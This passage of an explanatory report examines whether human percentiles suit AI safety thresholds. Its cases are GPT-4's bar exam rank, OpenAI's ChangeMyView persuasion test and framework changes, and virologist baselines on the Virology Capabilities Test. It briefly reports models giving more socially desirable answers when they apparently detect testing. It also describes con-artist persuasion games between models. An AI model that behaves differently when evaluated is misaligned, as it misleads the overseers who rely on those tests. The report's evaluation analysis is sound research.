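| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | About 333 |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 340 |

A legal trigger set at "the 90th percentile of bar candidates" could therefore be anywhere from 300 to 340 points. On Google DeepMind's scale, which compares systems with skilled adults, GPT-4 would be on the edge of Expert when measured against the February group, Competent against the July group, and below Competent against people who had passed.

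To place GPT-4's writing at the 15th percentile of people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, although some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores. If scores on the two halves have a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9, then keeping his other assumptions, GPT-4 would rank at about the 16th to 21st percentile, still below most new lawyers.

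Rank among people who passed is also a slightly odd measure of legal skill. Martínez points out that candidates gain nothing professionally from scoring above the pass mark, so many presumably stop studying once they expect to pass. A higher score on a law school admission test, by contrast, can get someone into a better school.

### The essay marks and the reply

Official bar graders work from detailed guidance on each question and train together, practising on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's graders were two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer. Martínez objects that they reported no formal marking scheme and no training in bar grading, and that at first they knew whose work they were marking. The graders compared the answers with good ones released by Maryland's examiners, but the marks those had received are unknown. They had also split each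 essay question into parts and given the model one part at a time. Other lawyers who marked samples without knowing their origin gave equal or higher marks, though apparently they had no official guidance either.

Errors in these marks would affect GPT-4's percentile much more than whether it passed. If its writing deserved nine points fewer, its written score would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers, and its total score from the 62nd to about the 52nd. It would still pass comfortably in every state that uses the exam. It would have to lose more than 28 points to fail where the pass mark is 270. The criterion-referenced claim that GPT-4 passed is therefore well supported, but its percentile, a norm-referenced claim, depends on details that nobody recorded.

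Martínez ran the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. But the score depended on the instructions. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9%, which is the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers. With more detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, the 87th percentile. A regulator would have to decide which of these to treat as the model's score. For a safety threshold, the higher one seems more relevant, since people who want to misuse a model can write good instructions too.

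Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, since they suspected the pandemic had set law students back. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of official distributions made any conversion difficult. Neither reason addresses his main objection, because February candidates are mostly repeaters in any year. In the final version of their paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading, and say they debated each essay mark and tried to err on the low side.

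### Seen questions and missing questions

Martínez's corrections would apply equally to a human candidate with 298 points. Other problems arise only because the candidate was a machine.

One problem is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Law students practise on old questions but don't see the new ones until exam day. If a language model has memorized the questions it is tested on, its score can't be compared with the norms for human test-takers. OpenAI describes searching its training data for exam questions, rescoring each exam without any it found, and reporting the lower result. According to Katz and colleagues, the search found none of their bar questions. Simple copying is therefore unlikely, although such a search could miss a paraphrased question or an online discussion of the answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal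 practice, argues that we should assume GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar questions. It also says that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention a check for this exam, which seems to be wrong.

Even with entirely new questions, the bar exam tests GPT-4 and people differently. People take it without books, and much of the difficulty is remembering the rules. Martínez argues that GPT-4's training makes it, in effect, an open-book candidate. Oranje (2023), who directs testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, because he would expect anyone with access to so much legal expertise to work out the answers. The norms measure how unusual a score is among people who have to memorize the law, and the same score is less impressive from a machine that has already absorbed it.

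Exams also leave out whatever people find easy. A question that every candidate gets right doesn't change anyone's rank, so examiners have no reason to include it. Such questions can change the ranking a great deal when a machine is ranked alongside people. On the multiple-choice half, the average student got 68% and GPT-4 got 76%. A longer test might give 100 points for these questions and 100 more for things any law graduate can do, such as citing only cases that exist or remembering what a client said yesterday. If people got all of the extra points and GPT-4 got 60, the average student would have 168 points and GPT-4 would have 136. GPT-4 would then outrank only students who got less than 36% on the original questions, where random guessing gives 25%.

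### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

If the exam measured the same legal ability in people and machines, both should struggle with roughly the same subjects. Across the seven subjects for which Katz and colleagues published scores, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average student's is only 0.25. Both did worst in civil procedure, but GPT-4's second-worst subject was torts (65%), one of the students' better subjects (71%), and its second-best was evidence (85%), where students averaged 65%. Seven subjects are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the finding from medical licensing questions that the order of difficulty for models barely matches the order for people.

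This is a question of measurement invariance, and most of the recent evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. Many of these include items with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People's scores on the two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' scores correlated at between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Habits of responding regardless of content explained 9–16% of the variation in people's answers and 81–90% in the models'.

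*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collects similar failures from earlier studies. When three models took a standard personality questionnaire, their answers did not group into the five traits found in human data, even where the usual consistency statistic looked good. In another study, models gave more socially desirable answers as they answered more questions, apparently because they detected that they were being tested. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations, equivalent to 18 points on an IQ scale, and was larger in more capable models.

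Researchers disagree about what a poor fit implies. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that it may show only that the questionnaire needs redesigning for machines. *GYROval* adds that surveys of human values often fail the same requirement across cultures, and that the creator of one well-known index rejects strict invariance altogether. Sühr and colleagues describe one weaker version of the condition, which requires each question to track the underlying trait equally strongly in both groups but allows the question to be easier for one of them. This may be enough for studying how traits relate to each other, but it is not enough for a percentile, because a test that is easier for machines ranks them above people of the same ability.

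A habit of agreeing matters much less on IQ tests, because they have right answers. No study seems to have checked invariance for a full IQ test taken by language models, although Hendrycks and colleagues award points in their definition of AGI for a model's percentile on one common type of puzzle. There are several reasons to doubt that an "IQ of 130" would mean the same thing for a model as for a person. IQ compares people with others of their own age, and a model has no comparable age. The norms also go out of date. More importantly, the score summarizes a few short tasks that happen to predict much else in people. Many IQ tests ask people to repeat a string of digits backwards, because those who can hold more digits in mind also tend to reason better, but a one-line computer program can reverse a million digits without being able to reason at all. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes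 the general point that a scale validated on people is not necessarily valid for a language model that can answer it.

### Professional exams since GPT-4

GPT-4's results are now more than three years old, and current models are far stronger. Even in 2025, most US medical licensing questions were easy for the models that Li and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a 2026 model's bar exam percentile as careful as Martínez's for GPT-4. The choice of comparison group would hardly matter for a model that gets nearly everything right, since a score of 370 is at the 99th percentile or higher in all four groups in Martínez's tables, but the percentile would also have reached its ceiling.

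## Persuasion percentiles in OpenAI's safety framework

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI used a human percentile as evidence about whether its models were safe to release, whereas no safety decision seems to have depended on GPT-4's bar exam percentile. OpenAI compared its models' arguments with replies that people had posted on Reddit, and reported the results in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model.

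### The ChangeMyView test

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which has about 4 million members, people post an opinion with their reasons, and other members try to talk them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta".

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the company's test based on this forum. OpenAI collected posts and "existing persuasive human responses", then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders read a post with either a human or an AI reply and used a rubric to rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a random model reply would be rated higher than a random human reply, and called this the model's percentile relative to humans.

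Four models, including o1 and the older GPT-4o, scored roughly in the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI reserved the label "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep research System Card*, both from early 2025, gave the same range for those newer systems. Earlier scores had risen quickly. *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* (Ars Technica, 2025) put the ChatGPT of 2022 at the 38th percentile and o1-mini, released in September 2024, at the 77th. By December, OpenAI placed o1-mini in the 80th to 90th percentile too, so a single model's score could apparently shift by a few points between rounds of testing.

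### From a percentile to a risk level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its safety framework, had four levels of risk for persuasion.

| Level | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
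| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release. OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and deep research Medium.

None of the four risk level definitions contains a percentile, and OpenAI never published a rule for converting percentiles into risk levels. The o1 system card says only that the model writes about as persuasively as people do, does not outperform "top human writers", and therefore falls short of High. If the 95th percentile were a rank among the forum's members, 200,000 members would rank above it, and very few of them could sway a national election. A model could then be clearly superhuman on the test and still be far below High. The 2023 framework also used the word "superhuman", but for its Critical level.

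Low cost was part of the danger described in the framework. Persuasive ability was defined by the kind of human content that a model could produce for almost nothing, and a Medium model was compared to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". When OpenAI rated deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, it argued that the tool was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. That argument is sensible, but it doesn't rely on the percentile, which is the same however much a reply costs to produce.

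### What the percentile ranks

OpenAI's test compared individual replies, and OpenAI said only that the result "can be roughly interpreted" as a percentile among humans. The Ars Technica headline says that the models beat 82% of Reddit users. The share of replies a model beats can be very different from the share of users it beats.

Suppose the quality of human replies follows a bell curve, and the model's replies vary just as much. If a random model reply has an 85% chance of beating a random human reply, the average model reply is about 1.47 standard deviations above the average human reply, and better than 93% of human replies. Writers' averages vary less than single replies, because each writer produces both good and bad ones. If differences between writers account for a quarter of the variance in human replies, the standard deviation of writers' averages is half that of single replies.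 Measured in that smaller unit, the model's average is 2.9 standard deviations above the typical writer's, and higher than that of 99.8% of writers.

On the same assumptions, only about one writer in 600,000 would average as high as a model at the 95% line. That is about seven of the forum's 4 million members, compared with 200,000 if the percentile ranked people. OpenAI did not publish the information needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

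A model's percentile also depends on which human replies it is compared with. OpenAI called these replies "persuasive" but didn't say how it selected them. If it used ordinary replies, many were probably written quickly by people with no reason to try hard. If it used only the best tenth, a model reply that beat 85% of those would beat 98.5% of all replies.

The five-point scale causes a further problem because ties must be common, and OpenAI counts a model reply as a win only if its mark is higher than the human reply's. If graders give 5 out of 5 to more than 5% of the human replies, no model can pass the 95% line, even if all its replies get full marks. Averaging several graders' marks for each reply would raise this limit, but OpenAI does not mention doing so. Sampling error is a smaller problem. It would be about two percentage points either way if OpenAI split the 3,000 evaluations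 evenly between four models and the human baseline.

The forum's members are a convenience norming sample of people who like to argue in writing, in English, for no pay. We don't know their ages or education, and frequent posters may be counted many times. They don't represent adults in general well. They are also the wrong comparison group for the High level, which it would be more natural to compare with professional campaigners, advertisers or fraudsters.

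### Good marks and changed minds

Even a perfect ranking of arguments would not show how many minds they change. The graders had not written the posts and may never have held the views in them. A grader who already thinks shoes are fine indoors can give an argument for shoes full marks without changing their mind. A clumsy personal story that scores badly on the rubric might still persuade the original poster.

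OpenAI could have checked whether the graders' marks predicted which human replies earned deltas, because the forum records them. If they did, the percentile would be better evidence of real persuasion, but the system cards report no such check. Getting deltas for model replies would have meant posting them to people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Even a delta doesn't show lasting persuasion, since a poster who awards one may return to the old opinion within a week.

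OpenAI's other persuasion tests suggest that the percentiles missed differences between models. In the game MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. Before OpenAI added safety measures, o1 got a payment in about 24% of conversations and o3-mini in 79%, although both models were in the same percentile range on ChangeMyView. A regulator who saw only the percentiles would have thought the two models equally persuasive. However, MakeMePay is weak evidence about persuading people, because the victim is also a model.

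### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In the deep research card of February 2025, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how someone personalizes content, spreads it at scale and presents it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published soon after, no longer included the ChangeMyView test. The only persuasion tests left were MakeMePay and a game in which one model tricks another into saying a codeword. OpenAI still rated the model Medium.

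In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. The new version fully covers a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and tests that closely track the risk. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It pointed to its existing ban on using its products for political manipulation and its investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

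OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails. Severity alone is a weak explanation, because the 2023 framework defined catastrophe similarly and still included persuasion. Measurability is a better explanation, given the trouble with the ChangeMyView test. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible is another, since propaganda usually works over months and voters can change their minds again. That requirement would exclude slow political damage however persuasive models became.

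Critics objected to the removal. Shortly before OpenAI published the 2023 framework, its chief executive Sam Altman had predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "Research Category", OpenAI's label for risks that it studies without full tracking. This seems the strongest complaint, because if the problem was that nobody could measure persuasion well, it belonged in a category for risks that need better measurement. The argument about society is also incomplete, because lawmakers expected to respond to persuasive AI need to know how persuasive it is.

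Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, told Fortune (2025) that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Regulation brought persuasion back into OpenAI's safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a key risk. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions.

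### Thresholds built on a described person

The three remaining categories in OpenAI's framework (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) have no percentiles. In two of them, the High threshold refers to a type of person instead. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", to create a known threat. It reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

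The engineer is a standard for the model's own work, much as the median adult is in a percentile. The novice, by contrast, uses the model, and the threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. A model could know more virology than any professor and still not reach this threshold if novices could not follow its advice at the lab bench.

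A described person is easier to picture than a percentile, but the threshold still depends on a reference population. Engineers with ten years' experience vary widely in ability, and "highly performant" presumably means above average by an unknown amount. OpenAI does fix the date of its baselines, which percentile rules often leave open. It measures help to the novice against the tools available in 2021, and the effect on its researchers against how they worked in 2024, so the standard doesn't rise as people get used to AI. Testing against it gets harder each year, though, because nobody works the way they did in 2021 any more.

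The cybersecurity thresholds don't compare models with people. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This standard is criterion-referenced, since it wouldn't change if every human hacker became twice as good.

Other companies use similar descriptions. In 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. This level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, regardless of how the models rank against humans. In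 April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a second type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

### Deciding that a model has reached a level

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. It uses "holistic judgment", so a test score isn't decisive by itself, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendation.

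OpenAI notes that its reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind also combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment, which ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

These thresholds leave much for the companies to decide. Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework contains almost no information about the tests, so outsiders have to look for them in the system cards. Outsiders can't check a description such as "mid-career research engineer" without knowing which tasks are used to represent the engineer's job.

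OpenAI has dealt with some of this uncertainty by taking precautions before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. In both cases, OpenAI applied safeguards because the evidence did not show that the model was below the threshold. It did the opposite with the ChangeMyView results, treating models as less than superhuman until the evidence showed otherwise.

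### Harm or rank

The case for basing thresholds on harm is that danger has no fixed relationship to human rank, and an AI system can become dangerous while it is still well below the level of a skilled person. Suppose a gifted campaigner meets 30 people a day and persuades three of them. A chatbot that persuades only one reader in a thousand would rank near the bottom of any test that compared single conversations, but if it reached a million readers a day, it would persuade 1,000 of them.

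A model may also become dangerous only above human level, or surpass people without becoming dangerous. It might answer questions about nuclear engineering better than every living engineer, but a terrorist who used it would still need fissile material, which is expensive, hard to hide and tightly controlled by governments. OpenAI cites these barriers as one reason for moving nuclear weapons to its Research Categories. A machine may also reach a dangerous result by a different method from a person's. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more moves, at a time when the grandmasters probably still had better intuition. If a threshold requires a system to match people at every relevant skill, the system could therefore become dangerous before reaching it.

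The most direct alternative is a limit on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set such limits. For instance, US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. An AI rule might limit how much a model can raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only insofar as it leads to harm.

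Koessler and colleagues also concede the main objection, that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. Suppose a government would accept one additional successful biological attack every 1,000 years, and that 20 people a year would attempt one. A model could then raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000, a change too small for any uplift trial to detect. If 200 people a year would try, the limit would fall to 1 in 200,000, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the lower estimate of how many would try. They therefore recommend an indirect approach: set an acceptable level of risk, model how AI could lead to the harm, find the capability at which the risk becomes too high, and test for that capability.

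A threshold based on harm covers only the harms that somebody has thought of and modelled. A system that outperforms nearly everyone at most tasks may be dangerous in ways that nobody has listed, so a high rank against humans can at least give a regulator reason to look more closely. Rank works less well as the final test, because OpenAI could easily calculate the ChangeMyView percentile but learned little from it about elections or fraud.

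Experts seem to favour the indirect approach. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, reports a late-2024 survey in which specialists rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
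| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Models of how harm could occur should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Studies of human uplift should guide them | 0.61 |
| They should match a level of unacceptable risk | 0.54 |

The last three rows list the only options the survey offered for justifying a capability threshold, so it doesn't show how many experts would have chosen rank among people. It also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea. The experts worried almost equally about estimating risk and about testing capabilities, which weakens the claim that capability thresholds are much easier to apply than risk thresholds. They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average of exactly zero.

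Schuett and colleagues found that respondents in the private sector were neutral on tying capability thresholds to unacceptable risk (−0.08), while all other respondents were mildly in favour (0.70). Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and strongly opposed letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43). OpenAI chose the forum, the graders and the 95% threshold for its persuasion test, and later decided by itself to stop using the test.

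## Expert virologists as the reference group

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compares models with trained virologists, whereas OpenAI compared its models' arguments with the replies of unpaid forum members. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the test in April 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it to measure how well a model can work out why a virology experiment has failed and what to do next.

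Virologists learn much of this from practice and colleagues, because textbooks rarely cover it. Biosecurity researchers think a lack of such knowledge has helped keep untrained people from making biological weapons, so they want to know whether a chatbot can supply it. The same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, and SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is.

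### How the test works

For the test described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. It required at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. The virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

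Each virologist in the human baseline answered questions matched to the areas of expertise they had named. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), none of them had helped to write or review the questions they received. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio describes asking colleagues as the usual way to solve such problems, so the baseline represents virologists working without help they would normally have.

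Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers must select every correct one and no others. There is no partial credit, so someone can judge most statements correctly and still score low. The experts averaged 22.1%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. If a question has six statements and each judgement is independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets 23% of questions right, and someone who judges 87% correctly gets 43%. On individual statements, o3 may therefore have been only about nine percentage points better than the experts.

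| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o1 | 35% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |

The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists on each question. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at finding that consensus, and that models have learned it from the writing of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. It is looking for ways to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

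### Thirty-six experts, or perhaps 57

The published percentages suggest that 36 experts took the test. They give the share of experts that each of six models outscored, from 53% for GPT-4o to 94% for o3. All six correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 36, and no other group smaller than 64 fits. If there were 36 experts, o3 beat 34 of them, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its share is 81% to 99%. AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile, which would instead fit 57 experts, of whom o3 beat 54. The interval would then be 85% to 99%.

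Neither count is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that o3 was above the 90th percentile of virologists. A model exactly at the 90th percentile would have a 29% chance of beating at least 34 of 36 experts. If two experts outscore the model, testers need a sample of 61 experts to show with the same confidence that it is above the 90th percentile.

These calculations also assume that SecureBio drew its experts at random from all virologists, but it recruited people who attended a conference or answered an email. It required only one year of graduate research, so a virologist who has run a high-security laboratory for 20 years might do much better than this group.

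### A different exam for each expert

SecureBio compared each model with each expert on that expert's own questions and counted how many experts the model beat. The 94% is therefore the share of experts the model beat, not an ordinary percentile, which requires everyone to take the same test. Two experts' scores cannot be compared directly, because one of them may have had harder questions.

This method favours the experts in one respect, because they answer questions only in their strongest areas while the model has to cover the whole field. If every virologist had to answer all 322 questions, most would presumably score lower, and the models would rank higher. SecureBio's version is a harder test for the models, and it resembles laboratory practice, where people take a problem to whoever knows the method best.

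But the model's percentile also depends on how many questions each expert answers. Suppose every expert has the same ability and gets 22% of questions right on average, while the model gets 44%. With ten questions per expert, luck affects the scores a lot, and the model beats about 80% of the experts. With 20 questions it beats about 91%, and with 100 it beats nearly all of them. A regulator could therefore move the model from the 80th percentile to the 99th just by commissioning a longer test.

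This problem may have affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than o1 on the full test but beat fewer experts. If there were 36 experts, the difference was only three people, which could easily be chance. Another possible explanation is that many of the experts worked in areas where o1 was stronger, which would raise its percentile because an area with ten experts counts ten times as much as an area with one. A trigger based on the percentile instead of the score would have treated o1 as the more capable model.

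### Safeguards in 2025 and scores since

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said it could not clearly rule out this level of risk. OpenAI gave a similar reason later that year when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

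Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 on the VCT, but no percentile triggered the decision. One factor was its own trial, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) found the threshold for that trial hard to interpret because it seemed to require a fivefold improvement on a score of 25%, which would be 125%. Anthropic had also stated that the VCT was saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between models, because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg questioned this, since the best score at the time was still below 44%.

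Ho and Berg nevertheless thought the safeguards largely justified. They consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous because tests leave out so much of real laboratory work. On this view, a score below expert level can reassure a developer, but a higher score does not show that the model is dangerous.

AI Frontiers warns of the opposite mistake. As models improve, companies have begun setting their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist would fall below them, despite having enough skill to cause serious harm.

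Reaching expert level no longer distinguishes between models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a July 2026 revision of the VCT with 279 questions, and experts average 21.1% on the text-only part. On a companion test about human pathogens, Beam and twelve other open models scored between 48% and 61%, against 31% for experts. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it judged the model by whether it added to the risk from comparable open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even an open model built for writing code roughly matched the experts on the VCT's text questions.

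Scores for closed models have become harder to interpret because the models often refuse to answer. In later testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests, but did better than other models on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong answers can understate a well-guarded model's ability, while leaving them out limits the score to the questions the model answered, which may not be the ones that matter for safety.

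### Trials with novices

A model's rank among virologists does not show how much it helps people who aren't virologists. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this uplift on computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave questions from eight tests, including the VCT, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Only ten of them, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, worked on the VCT. These ten alternated between questions on which they could use several leading models and questions on which they could use the internet but not those models.

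The ten novices got 27.7% of VCT questions right with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts got 22.2%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question. The group was also small, and the researchers assigned the two conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. Still, a fivefold difference is hard to explain by chance or practice. On most tests for which the researchers had data, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help, so the novices probably lowered the scores.

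The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose the models, which included o3, partly for their results on tests such as the VCT. The models' safety filters were off.

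| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (p = 0.059). The group with models also had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

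### Why the rank and the trial disagree

On one reading, the VCT overstates how useful a model is, because a virologist has written each question in precise technical language and included the relevant details. Novices have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognize a bad answer and physically carry out a good one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight.

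On the other reading, the trial understates what the models could do. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had just four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, though more than two thirds of VCT questions include one. The group with models also got further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

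Both readings can be partly right. The trial is better evidence about novices than the percentile is, because it measured what people achieved in a laboratory. It makes a very large average effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025 but does not rule out a doubling, and those models are now well over a year old. Neither study tested trained biologists, who could probably make better use of expert advice and would also be more capable of misusing it.

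The disagreement affects how much weight a threshold should give to the number of users. AI Frontiers argues that models multiply the risk of an attack, because only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. This assumes that access to a virologist's advice gives people something like a virologist's skill. If only one novice in 20 completes the core tasks with a model's help, and about as many do without it, models raise the risk far less than the number of users suggests.

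### What developers report about their human baselines

Readers can judge a comparison with experts only if the developer describes the experts. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. For a human baseline, a developer must at least report:

- how many people took part, with their qualifications and specific fields
- a summary of their scores
- how much time they had and which resources they could use

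For full credit, the developer must also describe how it recruited the participants, how precise their scores are, how long they typically spent on a question and how their test differed from the model's. SecureBio, for example, gave people only the questions that matched their expertise. The developer's own report must include all of these details, even if someone else ran the baseline and published them elsewhere.

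*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological tasks that involve coding, covers much of this in a few sentences. Its developers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, checked their CVs, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. To check for AI use, they reviewed screenshots of the biologists' work and compared their answers with model-written ones.

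A developer that leaves out a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to look similar to the last one, models can collectively and gradually reach a worrying level of ability without any single report showing cause for alarm. Reflection AI's reasoning about Beam is open to this objection, although the company did report expert scores.

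Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these three because they were among the most detailed available. The reports predate STREAM, so the check is better read as a list of gaps than as a verdict on compliance.

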